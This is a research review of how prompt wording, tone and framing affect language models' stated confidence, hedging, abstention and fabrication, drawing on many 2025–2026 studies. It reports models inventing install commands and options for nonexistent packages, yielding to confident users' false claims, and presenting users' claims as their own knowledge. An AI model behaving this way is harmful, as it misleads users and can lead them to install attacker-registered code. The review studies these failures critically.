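$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i)\bigr|$$

If "Gearie" always gets 80% and "Mackay" always gets 30%, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, so the sensitivity on that question is 0.5.

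The table gives average results for five of the ten methods on PopQA, the dataset on which the models were least accurate.

| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
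| Classifier reading internal activity after the answer | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Classifier reading internal activity before the answer | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first version of their paper, Xia and colleagues said that common methods were not robust to prompt changes. In the current version, they report that most methods are robust. They give stated confidence a score of 0.98 or 0.99 on all four datasets.

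These figures are a little less reassuring than they look. Robustness cannot fall below 0.5, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5. An average can also hide a few extreme cases. The overall robustness of stated confidence, 0.986, corresponds to an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. That could mean confidence varies slightly on every question, or that it stays the same on 97% of them and swings between 0% and 100% on the rest.

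The 123-billion-parameter Mistral model correctly answered "titanium" to a trivia question under all ten instructions, but it stated 100% confidence under five of them and 0% under the other five. The question mistakenly called titanium's atomic number its atomic weight, which might explain some doubt about the answer, but that mistake was present under all ten instructions.

A model can also keep its confidence steady by always stating a high number. On PopQA, the models' stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.61, and it hardly changed when the answer did. Xia and colleagues compared pairs of answers with different meanings. Stated confidence differed by 0.084 when both answers were right or both were wrong, and by 0.089 when only one was right, so it barely reflected correctness. When confidence was measured by the probability of "True", the differences were 0.231 and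 0.347. This measure was less robust than stated confidence but more informative to the user.

The experiment is milder than a test on paraphrased questions because the question never changes. Only the instruction varies, and the models see it only when they answer. The later request for a confidence figure always has the same form. Xia and colleagues suggest that stated confidence moves so little because the model's input at that stage is nearly the same each time.

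The test is even milder because it counts only answers equivalent to the default one. On PopQA, only 64% of the instructions produced such an answer, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. Excluding the others is the right way to separate changes in confidence from changes in answer, but the excluded cases may well include the questions the model knew least about, where a user would most need a reliable confidence estimate.

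### Rewording the request for a number

Xia and colleagues also kept the answer instruction fixed and varied the request for confidence. Robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, meaning the average standard deviation rose about sixfold, to 8.7 percentage points.

Not all of the seven requests used by Xia and colleagues were strict paraphrases. Some asked for a number on a different scale, and some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Two others asked the model to choose from 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Xia and colleagues counted "Almost Certain" as 95%, so a model that gave 100% as a number could not give the same answer in words. The request for "certainty", as printed, asks for a number from 0 to 10, although the paper describes its scale as 0 to 1. Stated confidence shifted less when the scale or noun changed than when the model had to choose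 a phrase, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner but much smaller test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They fixed the answers that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had given to 99 trivia questions, then asked for confidence again in two other ways. In one version they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and in the other for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one.

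| Model | New request | Average change | Answers crossing 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 5.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 6.6 points | 6.1% |

A developer who showed users only answers with at least 80% confidence would therefore have decided differently on four to nine of the 99 questions just because the request was phrased differently. The sample is too small to say which phrasing is better, since the models made only nine and eight errors. DeepSeek's figures are better evidence than Sonnet's because Meyer and colleagues could run DeepSeek at temperature zero, which minimises randomness. Sonnet's interface did not let them lower the temperature, so its figures may include some random variation.

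DeepSeek's calibration also depended on when it was asked for its confidence. It answered 91% of the questions correctly. When it stated its confidence along with the answer, its ECE was 0.03. When it rated the same answer in a separate call, its average stated confidence was 78% and its ECE was 0.13. So two researchers could reach different conclusions about the model's calibration from the same answers.

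Rewording a prompt can determine whether a model states a confidence number at all. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked each model for its confidence after it answered and recorded how often a program could find a number in the reply. With one plain paraphrase of the task, the program found a number in at most 5% of Mistral-7B's replies on three of the five datasets, and in 0.2% on one of them. With three other versions of the prompt, the share ranged from 29% to 100%. A calibration score that skips replies without a number would leave out this failure.

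Overconfidence on hard questions appears to change less with wording than individual confidence figures do. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the five main models that Karmakar and Chatterjee studied stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. All five remained overconfident when asked for a percentage rather than a decimal, and for four of them the gap changed by less than 10 points. The models were not consistently overconfident on easier tests. They have at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current frontier models.

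### The form of the answer

A paraphrased question may lead a model to write the same answer differently, for example "T. Gearie" instead of "Thomas Gearie". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested whether such differences affect stated confidence in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with an answer already filled in, as though the model had just written it, and asked only for the probability that the answer was correct.

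On trivia questions whose answers had several accepted spellings, the models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form of the right answer than in the first alternative listed. There was no difference when the two strings were identical. The models would usually have written the standard form themselves, so familiarity may explain the effect.

Whether the answer was right had surprisingly little effect on the models' confidence. Across the four datasets, the right answer received just 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of pairs the two received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, such as the right answer to a different question, which received 18% on average. When Kim and Kang filled in a model's own earlier answer, its confidence moved by at most 2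 points on average in any setting, so merely supplying an answer doesn't explain the larger differences.

Kim and Kang's main experiment examined token confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Researchers often compare this with stated confidence to see which better predicts accuracy. Kim and Kang kept the answers and stated figures fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated token confidence. Token confidence averaged 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had asked for an answer and a probability.

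The longer prompt also changed how answers ranked by token confidence. After the bare question, a right answer had a 57% chance of a higher token confidence than a wrong one. After the longer prompt, the chance was 76%. For stated confidence it was 70%, so token confidence went from being the worse guide to the better one. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the prompt changed which measure was better, by a margin too large to put down to chance.

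Most of the effect came from the instruction, since moving the label "Answer:" elsewhere in the prompt made little difference. So whether models' stated confidence appears better or worse than their token probabilities depends partly on the prompt, which many papers do not report in full.

### Rewording the question itself

The closest match to the lighthouse case is an experiment by Matta and colleagues, who reworded questions using the fill-in-the-blank patterns of Elazar and colleagues and then asked the model for its confidence. Their main model was a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family. They report that its stated confidence differed by only 2.5 percentage points on average between the two wordings of each fact in a sample of 1,500.

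But the same model also stated near-total confidence on SimpleQA, whether its answers were right or wrong. Matta and colleagues therefore attribute the small difference to saturation, meaning that the figures are too close to 100% to vary much. The small difference is not evidence that the model's underlying judgment is steady.

Matta and colleagues also measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agree, which differed by 16 points between the two wordings. Sampling noise could account for much of that difference. If the true share is 50%, two independent sets of 16 samples will differ by about 14 points on average, even with identical wording. They reject noise as the explanation because, on six other models, the measured spread increased with more samples, whereas noise should have decreased. They don't report the obvious control of repeating the identical wording.

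Results for nine other models look much worse, but they are not comparable with the 2.5 points from pairs of wordings. The spread in stated confidence across wordings of the same fact averaged 12 points for Gemma 3n, 17 for Gemma 3 27B, 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 64 for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's appendix lists only 35 facts for this test, with about six wordings each, and more wordings give more chances of an outlying figure. Some wordings may also have produced different answers, which would make a change in confidence reasonable.

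The paper contradicts itself on model size, reporting in one place that smaller models are more sensitive to wording and in another that sensitivity grows with size among the Llama models. In the table, the spread in stated confidence for the Llama models is 21 points at 1 billion parameters, 55 at 3 billion, 31 at 8 billion and 64 at 70 billion, which only loosely supports growth with size. The results are good evidence that stated confidence can vary widely for some models, but not of how much it typically varies.

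Token probabilities also change with wording. *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, a 2025 study of how models judge causal statements, found that the probabilities models assigned to the answer options had an average correlation below 0.2 across paraphrases for every model but one. The exception, a base version of Qwen-7B, had correlations above 0.7. It ranked the options in roughly the same order across paraphrases, but their probabilities still shifted substantially.

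*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) reports a more favourable result by adding up the probabilities of all the phrases that mean the same thing. In one illustration, a model given a patient's record assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". After a rewording, it assigns 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent action stays at 60%. A further step, fitted on separate examples, converts such totals into probabilities for the possible states of the world.

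Dixon tested the method on two models, using text compiled from Federal Reserve economic data and simulated cases in which the correct probabilities were known exactly. The estimates were more accurate than the confidence figures the same models printed, and they changed little under ordinary paraphrases. They did change with the order in which the prompt presented the evidence.

That exception matters because reordering the facts in a prompt normally leaves the information unchanged. A test that only swaps synonyms and rearranges clauses could miss this weakness. The stability under paraphrase was also found in the converted estimates, so it does not show that the numbers a user would see are equally stable.

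### Do words of doubt mean anything consistent?

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they see only a hedge such as "probably" or "I think", or no hedge at all. For hedging to be honest, a model should hedge more when it is more uncertain.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured what each hedge means for a given model instead of assuming that the model uses it as people do. For each sentence in a reply, they had the model answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of new replies that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these shares over all the sentences containing a given hedge. If the sentences with "probably" average 72%, then "probably" means 72% for that model on that dataset.

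The meanings of hedges carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with average errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. They carried over less well to other datasets, where GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, so the same hedge may signal different levels of confidence on different kinds of questions.

Different hedges also expressed similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the confidence behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's various hedges typically varied by only 8% of its average. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently from one dataset to the next when Liu and Cohan included the absence of a hedge as one of the items to rank. Without that item, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. For these models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge,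 but not much from which hedge it is.

If a paraphrase changed the model's answer from "probably Mackay" to "I think it was Mackay", it would matter little because both express doubt, but a change to a plain "Mackay" would leave the user unaware that the answer is uncertain.

The prompt told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results may not describe how often they hedge unprompted. Agreement between replies is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can repeat a mistake. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek made nine errors, and for four of them all three further samples repeated the original wrong answer.

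Changing the general instructions did affect hedging. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the differences in confidence between hedges shrank in each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation fell from 29% to 13% of the average. But the new instructions added a claim about the model, so they were not a paraphrase of the old ones.

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether models hedge under one wording of a factual question but not another. Existing paraphrase experiments tend not to record such changes. Faghih and colleagues used labels that don't separate hedged answers from unhedged ones. Xia and colleagues told their judge model to treat "I'm pretty sure it's X" as equivalent to "X", which makes sense for comparing answers but leaves hedging out of the results.

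Asking for only a bare answer causes a similar problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a test with 30 paraphrases of each question, far more than most studies use. But its prompts ask for a short phrase or only the name or date, which leaves the model little room to express doubt. On the original questions, the model's confidence score was near zero when it declined to answer and high when it answered wrongly. If the same is true of paraphrases, a model that switches from declining to answering wrongly would usually give the wrong answer confidently, without hedging.

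*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) provides the nearest published evidence on hedging under rewording. It covers questions about the human rights of different groups. How often models hedged still depended on which group the question named when the prompts were changed to add context or use negation. Hedging on these questions probably reflects caution about a contested subject rather than a missing fact, so the result can't be applied to questions like the one about the lighthouse keeper.

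## Do phrasing and tone decide whether a model makes things up?

Phrasing and tone probably affect how often a model makes things up, but what the user asks about matters much more. In the most direct test, coding models made things up in response to 64% of trick requests framed as internal documentation and 43% of those framed as a learner's question. The same models made things up in response to 94% of requests that named a JavaScript package that doesn't exist, but only 14% of those that misspelled the name of a real package.

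The evidence on tone is harder to interpret because a change of tone often gives the model new information. Whether the model's reaction is a fault therefore depends on which cues it should react to.

### Ten framings for impossible coding requests

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 coding requests, each with a trap. Most name a package, feature or algorithm that doesn't exist, or ask for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. They tested 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. On 91 solvable control requests, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses.

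One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. No such package exists, but 16 of the 17 models complied. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the made-up name, and anyone who then follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code.

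Across all 270 requests, 54% of replies contained fabricated content and 31% were refusals. The rest were sound answers, such as code that used the correct name of a misspelled package. About two thirds of the fabrications had no caveat. Another 19% of the fabrications included a warning that the thing might not exist or might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. The fabrication rates below include these hedged replies.

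A program wrapped each request in one of ten framings.

| Framing | Requests | Fabrication rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Modernising a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| "Here's a task" | 31 | 61% | 51–70% |
| Bare command | 30 | 58% | 48–68% |
| Tech lead asked for it | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| User on a deadline | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| Programming as a pair | 24 | 50% | 38–62% |
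| "How can I…?" | 21 | 49% | 38–60% |
| "Quick question, how do I…?" | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| "I'm learning…" | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

The fabrication rate was 21 points higher under the documentation framing than under the two framings with the lowest rates combined, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. The order of the framings stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request. They conclude that models fabricate more when a task sounds like approved, routine work than when it sounds like an open question. Social pressure from a deadline or a tech lead does not seem to be the main factor.

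This comparison is limited because each request appeared in only one framing, so the 64% and the 43% come from different requests. Some requests were much harder than others. Of the 270, 33 fooled at least 16 of the 17 models and 10 fooled none. The program assigned framings more or less at random, so it didn't systematically put harder requests in the documentation group. But with only 21 to 32 requests per framing, that group could have received more of them by chance.

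The interval of 8 to 34 points accounts for that kind of luck, but not for the choice of the highest and lowest framings out of ten. The intervals in the table imply a standard error of about 5.4 points per framing. If all ten framings had the same true rate, the highest of the ten estimates would still exceed the lowest by about 3.1 standard errors on average:

$$3.1 \times 5.4 \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

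So the observed gap is only slightly larger than chance alone would typically produce. Better evidence for a framing effect is that the three framings that ask how to do something have the three lowest rates. This would happen in only one of 120 random orderings, although the grouping was also chosen after seeing the results. A framing effect is plausible, but it could easily be much smaller than 21 points.

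The framings aren't strict paraphrases either. One asks for text that other people will read, while another says a short snippet is fine. But the framing doesn't affect whether a package exists, so an honest reply to a request for "dotenv-vault-lite" has to express the same doubt under all ten framings.

### Names that look right

Dasu and colleagues also found that models handled misspelled package names correctly 86% of the time, but made things up in response to 94% of requests for nonexistent npm packages. The researchers suggest that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with ones that look ordinary.

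The contrast is a little less striking than it seems. A model passed the misspelling test if it used the correct name, which it could do without noticing that the name in the request didn't exist. The 94% rate also applies only to JavaScript packages, compared with 87% for Rust, 63% for Python and Go, and 33% for Java.

Part of the difference also has a reasonable explanation. A misspelled name closely resembles one that appears often in the model's training data, so the error is easy to recognise. An unfamiliar but well-formed name could belong to a small package, or to one published after the model's training. That would justify uncertainty about whether the package exists, but it wouldn't justify inventing a page of options for it.

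Larger models did better mainly on theoretical impossibilities that textbooks describe. Models with at least 80 billion parameters fabricated answers to these 32% of the time, compared with 84% for the smallest models. On nonexistent npm and Rust packages, the larger group still fabricated 85% of the time. MiniMax-M3, one of the larger models, did so 50% of the time, so a rate as high as 85% is not inevitable. The test included no closed frontier models, which may do better.

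The type of name mattered outside programming too. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with questions about things that don't exist. Some names recombined parts of real names for species and medicines, and others belonged to invented businesses, events and products. All 13 models were more likely to accept the recombined names as real. GPT-4o accepted 66% of them and 19% of the others, while Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% and 10%. These rates pool ten wordings of the request, such as "Can you describe…?", so they don't show the effect of wording.

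### Which kinds of questions get wrong answers?

In a much larger study, *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features of questions that are associated with wrong answers. They analysed 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A language model labelled each question for 17 linguistic features, such as negation or nested clauses.

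Watson and colleagues then generated six paraphrases of each question and had GPT-4o answer them. They scored each reply using a judge model's verdict and two measures of text overlap. A question was "safe" if none of the six replies failed, "borderline" if one to three failed, and "risky" if four or more did. They fitted a statistical model to predict the category from the features.

The results are odds ratios. Suppose that 20% of questions without some feature are risky, which is odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 2.38 means that the odds for questions with the feature are 2.38 to 4, so about 37% of them are risky.

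| Feature of the question | Odds ratio for higher risk |
|---|---|
| Leaves out necessary detail | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Words that refer back, such as "it" | 1.24 |
| Rare words | 1.10 |
| Presupposition | 1.06 |
| Clear intention | 0.85 |
| Answerable | 0.33 |

These are correlations between different questions, not effects of rewording one question. The paraphrases served only to assign each question to a risk category. Questions with complex clauses may be about harder topics, in which case splitting the sentence in two would not help much.

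Such correlations can be misleading, as the figures for length show. Longer questions had lower risk overall, with an odds ratio of 0.81 for each step up in length. But among questions that called for a free-form answer, risk rose with length. The overall figure probably reflects the mix of datasets, since risk stayed low at every length when the answer could be copied from a passage. The odds ratios in the table don't adjust for the dataset either.

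Watson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and check whether the data contained enough otherwise similar questions with and without each feature. There were enough for missing detail and complex clauses, which makes those two associations more credible, but not for answerability and clear intention, which they treat as associations only.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of missing detail would not tell us about paraphrases, because adding detail changes the question. "Who was the first keeper?" has thousands of possible answers, so a model should ask which lighthouse the user means. Adding "at Orran Point" narrows them to one, and the model no longer needs to ask. Better questions may well get better answers, but that doesn't show that a model treats equivalent questions differently. Clause complexity is more relevant, because a writer can often simplify a sentence without changing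 what it asks.

The study also measures correctness rather than honesty. Its score doesn't distinguish an invented answer from an honest mistake, and an answer of "I don't know" to an answerable question would presumably count as a failure.

### Confident users and short answers

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 models respond to false or controversial claims in English, French and Spanish, including claims about conspiracy theories and fictional diseases. It presented the claims at three levels of confidence, with openings such as "Could it be true that…", "Many people seem to agree that…" and "I firmly believe that…". A model passed if it rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty.

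Ten of the 17 models did significantly worse when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. They included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of DeepSeek V3. None of the three Claude models or the three Llama models showed a significant effect. All 17 models answer without extended reasoning and date from early 2025 or before.

The openings differ in more than tone. A user who writes "Could it be true" is asking for a verdict, but "I firmly believe" isn't a question, so a model might respond to it without judging the claim. "Many people seem to agree" also adds weak evidence for the claim. There were about 227 unsure prompts and 353 confident ones per model, so the claims were probably not perfectly matched across levels of confidence.

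Le Jeune and colleagues found a slightly larger effect for brevity. They took questions from satirical articles and added a standing instruction such as "Answer the question briefly". One question asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a right-wing party, won an election. In their example of a bad reply, a model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders. Requests for short answers lowered the models' resistance to such questions by up to 20%, and the effect was significant for 11 of the 17 models. Each group of instructions included several wordings, so a single odd phrasing is unlikely to explain the result.

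Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a model needs space to explain why a premise is false. Reply lengths in the coding experiment fit this explanation, since the median refusal was 2,953 characters long and the median confident fabrication was 2,239. But a correction can be as short as "That story is satire", which is shorter than an invented agreement. Brevity also didn't seem to do much harm in the coding experiment, where the framing that said a short snippet was fine had one of the lowest fabrication rates. The effect of brevity may depend on whether a model has learned to reject a premise in a few words.

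### Questions that invite a yes

A speaker can also push for agreement by adding a few words, as in "Gearie was the first keeper, wasn't he?" *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested such additions on yes/no questions, along with synonyms and antonyms. Many of the open and commercial models answered "Yes" more often when a question was phrased to seek agreement. Some of these tendencies were present before the models were trained as assistants.

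The models had particular trouble with antonyms. Replacing a word with its opposite should normally reverse the answer, because if the answer to "Is the tower tall?" is yes, the answer to "Is the tower short?" should be no. A model that leans towards "Yes" will get one of the two wrong. This bias can also be mistaken for a change of opinion. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that this has happened in research on models' moral judgments. One remedy is to measure how far a model's agreement shifts between positive and negative pressure, as Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) do in *SWAY*.

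The results for newer models are more complicated. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" replies. He tested both options for each decision, which cancels out any constant lean towards "Yes". The models agreed 48% of the time with "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"

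Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", as Takayama and colleagues would predict, but many newer ones agreed less. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5 but fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 32 for Claude Fable 5. These newer models readily agreed when the user expressed a preference in another form, so their lower agreement after "right?" doesn't seem to be a sign of healthy independence. Putting "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

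The size of the "right?" effect also depended on the wording of the neutral question. When Parikh compared "I should go with Luna, right?" with "Should I go with Luna?", the drop averaged 17 points instead of 7. When the prompt named both options, the drop was about 1 point. The advantage of "maybe?" over "right?" was steadier, at 21 to 30 points in all three versions.

Parikh's results show that the form of a question still strongly affects current models' responses, and that the direction of the effect can change from one generation of models to the next. None of his questions has a correct answer, so the results aren't evidence that tentative users get more false answers.

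### When the conversation already contains a wrong answer

An answer earlier in the conversation can also put pressure on a model. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, that answer was a wrong one the model itself had given. When the passages were on topic but lacked the right answer, a confident assistant turn cut Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points, while an insistent user who also asked for confirmation raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points.

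Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When the conversation already included a confident wrong answer, Gemma still abstained on 190 of those questions but repeated the wrong answer on 160.

Abstaining more often wasn't always an improvement for gpt-oss. When the supplied passages contained the right answer, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4% once the user insisted on a wrong one. Of the 67 questions it no longer got right, it abstained on 34 and adopted the user's answer on 19. Many of those abstentions were probably not honest reports of ignorance, because it had answered the same questions correctly from the same passages without the pressure. Some may have been refusals to confirm a false claim, which would be more defensible.

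One comparison in the study comes much closer to isolating tone. The assistant had earlier given the same wrong answer in both conditions, either confidently ("The answer is…") or as a best guess it wasn't sure of. When the passages lacked the right answer, the confident version made all four models repeat the error 19 to 25 percentage points more often. Gemma, for example, repeated it in 50% of replies after the confident version and 31% after the unsure one.

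When the passages contained the right answer, the difference was under 2 points for three of the four models. The fourth, Nemotron, repeated the confident error 27.5% of the time and the hedged one 7.5%. So for most of these models, tone mattered mainly when they lacked the information to answer, which is also when they should have abstained.

### Which cues should a model respond to?

Models shouldn't have to ignore tone. A learner probably wants an explanation and a user on a deadline probably wants something that works, so the same facts can call for different replies. A user's confidence can also be good evidence, since someone who is sure of their own appointment time is more likely to be right about it than the model is.

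A framing can even be evidence that a package exists. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the unfamiliar package names that users mention are real. Suppose also that users say "our team is moving a service to this package" twice as often when it is real as when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the package exists become

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{2}{1} = \frac{2}{1}$$

and the probability rises from 50% to 67%. A model that becomes more confident for this reason is using the information in the request sensibly. The invariance requirement doesn't apply here, because the sentence about the team adds evidence that the plain question lacks.

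But this argument doesn't justify what the coding models did. The framing might be evidence that a package exists, but it contains no information about the package's functions, options or version numbers. A model without that information can only make it up. It could instead say that it doesn't recognise the package, ask for the documentation, and offer code that uses a package it recognises.

Different stakes don't justify it either. Many people may copy code from internal documentation, so a false package name there could do more harm than one in a reply to a single learner. Models that responded sensibly to the stakes would be more careful with documentation, but the documentation framing had the highest fabrication rate in the experiment by Dasu and colleagues.

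One way to judge a cue is to change its form while keeping the information it carries. Parikh compares "right?" with "I've settled on Luna", which both reveal the name the user prefers. A model that responded to the preference should treat them alike, but many newer models agreed with the user less when given one phrase and more when given the other.

Models seem to resist "right?" because of the wording itself, much as Moon's models reacted to a line offering "I abstain" as a reply. The difference in treatment could be justified if a user who asks "right?" might want a second opinion, while one who has settled on a name may gain nothing from hearing objections. Parikh therefore tried "I'm leaning toward Luna", which leaves the decision open. Of the 17 models in that test that resisted "right?", 15 agreed with the leaning user at least as often as with a neutral one.

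False claims about public facts are an easier case. Many people firmly believe conspiracy theories, so a user's confidence in one is almost no evidence that it is true. Politeness might be a reason to correct a confident user more gently, but ten models in *Phare* rejected fewer false claims when users were confident, which is more than a change in politeness.

The hardest case is a confident user who might know something that the model doesn't. A user who insists that Thomas Gearie was the first keeper at Orran Point may have visited the county archive. The model can reasonably treat "Gearie" as more likely than before and say that the user may be right but that it can't confirm the name. If it replies "Yes, Thomas Gearie was the first keeper", it presents the user's claim as its own knowledge, which is dishonest even if the name is correct.

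## How much of the variation is noise, faulty paraphrases or faulty grading?

Noise, faulty paraphrases and faulty grading probably explain a sizeable part of the variation between wordings, but not all of it. A consistent model can appear to abstain under one wording and answer under another because its replies are sampled at random, because the two wordings ask different things, or because the grader misread a reply. No one appears to have measured all three in one experiment on abstention, so any estimate has to combine results from different models and tasks.

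### Noise

Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked who first kept the Orran Point lighthouse, then answers "Mackay" when someone rewords the question. The rewording may have changed the answer, or the model may abstain half the time under either wording and have happened to abstain only the first time. With only one answer to each wording, we can't tell which explanation is right.

Asking each wording several times can separate them. Suppose a researcher puts five wordings to two models, four times each:

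| Wording | Model A abstains | Model B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.20 | 0 |
| Variance within wordings | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With $p_j$ for the abstention rate under wording *j*, $\bar{p}$ for the average rate and *J* for the number of wordings, the two variances are

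$$\text{between} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(p_j - \bar{p})^2, \qquad \text{within} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}p_j(1-p_j)$$

For model A, the four wordings with rates of 0 or 1 each contribute 0.25 to the first sum, which gives 1/5 = 0.20. Only the fifth wording varies from one attempt to the next, which gives 0.25/5 = 0.05. For model B, all the variation is within wordings. If these are the true rates, a study with one answer per wording would find a mixed set of answers every time for model A and 94% of the time for model B.

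With only four answers per wording, the measured rates can vary by luck. Even if the true rate is 0.5 under every wording, their expected variance is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The usual correction estimates each variance by dividing by one less than the number of wordings or answers, then subtracts the expected effect of luck from the variance between wordings. For model A, this gives 0.25 − 0.067/4, or about 0.23. For model B, it gives 0 − 0.333/4, which is negative, so researchers would report zero.

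A study of many questions also has to allow for some questions being harder than others. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore splits the variation in correctness into question difficulty, wording and run-to-run noise. Its main results use a simpler split with no separate term for noise, so the share attributed to wording can include noise and is only an upper limit.

The size of the noise depends heavily on what researchers measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the models' ideas were, while randomness within a model explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and randomness 34%. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how much abstention varies when they repeat the same prompt.

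Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, measured a noise floor for small models by having each one answer 12,148 multiple-choice questions five times at a low level of randomness. The questions are about people and don't contain enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is always "unknown". The noise floor is the share of abstentions in one run that became stereotyped answers in another. The study also found that training can teach a model to take any abstention option it is offered.

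| Model | Abstained | Abstentions that became stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 0.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83% | 0.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 10% or 14.5%, depending on the hardware and software |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 27% |

These figures probably understate how many abstentions disappeared, because they leave out abstentions that changed to answers against the stereotype. They also show why a paraphrase study needs a separate noise floor for each model. If rewording turned 10% of a model's abstentions into stereotyped answers, that would be strong evidence of a wording effect for Gemma-2-2B but no evidence of one for OLMo-2-1B.

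### What deterministic decoding settles

Deterministic decoding, which Faghih and colleagues used, doesn't always remove all the noise. The chips that run these models can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and this can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying with the same request. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts produced both outcomes over five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. The grader caused some of these switches, including at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 at temperature 0.

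If one of five runs differs from the others, 40% of the pairs of runs disagree, and if two differ, 60% do. Two runs of the same prompt at temperature zero would therefore give different outcomes about 2% to 7% of the time. Two wordings of a SimpleQA question gave different outcomes 14% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 22% for Qwen-3 1.7B, so noise of this size would explain some but not all of the variation. The comparison is rough because refusing a request is a different task from admitting ignorance.

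Short answers can vary less when a prompt is repeated. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 models whether statements were factually correct, then repeated the identical prompts. All but one of the models ran at temperature zero. Fourteen models gave the same verdict at least 99% of the time, and the least consistent did so 85% of the time.

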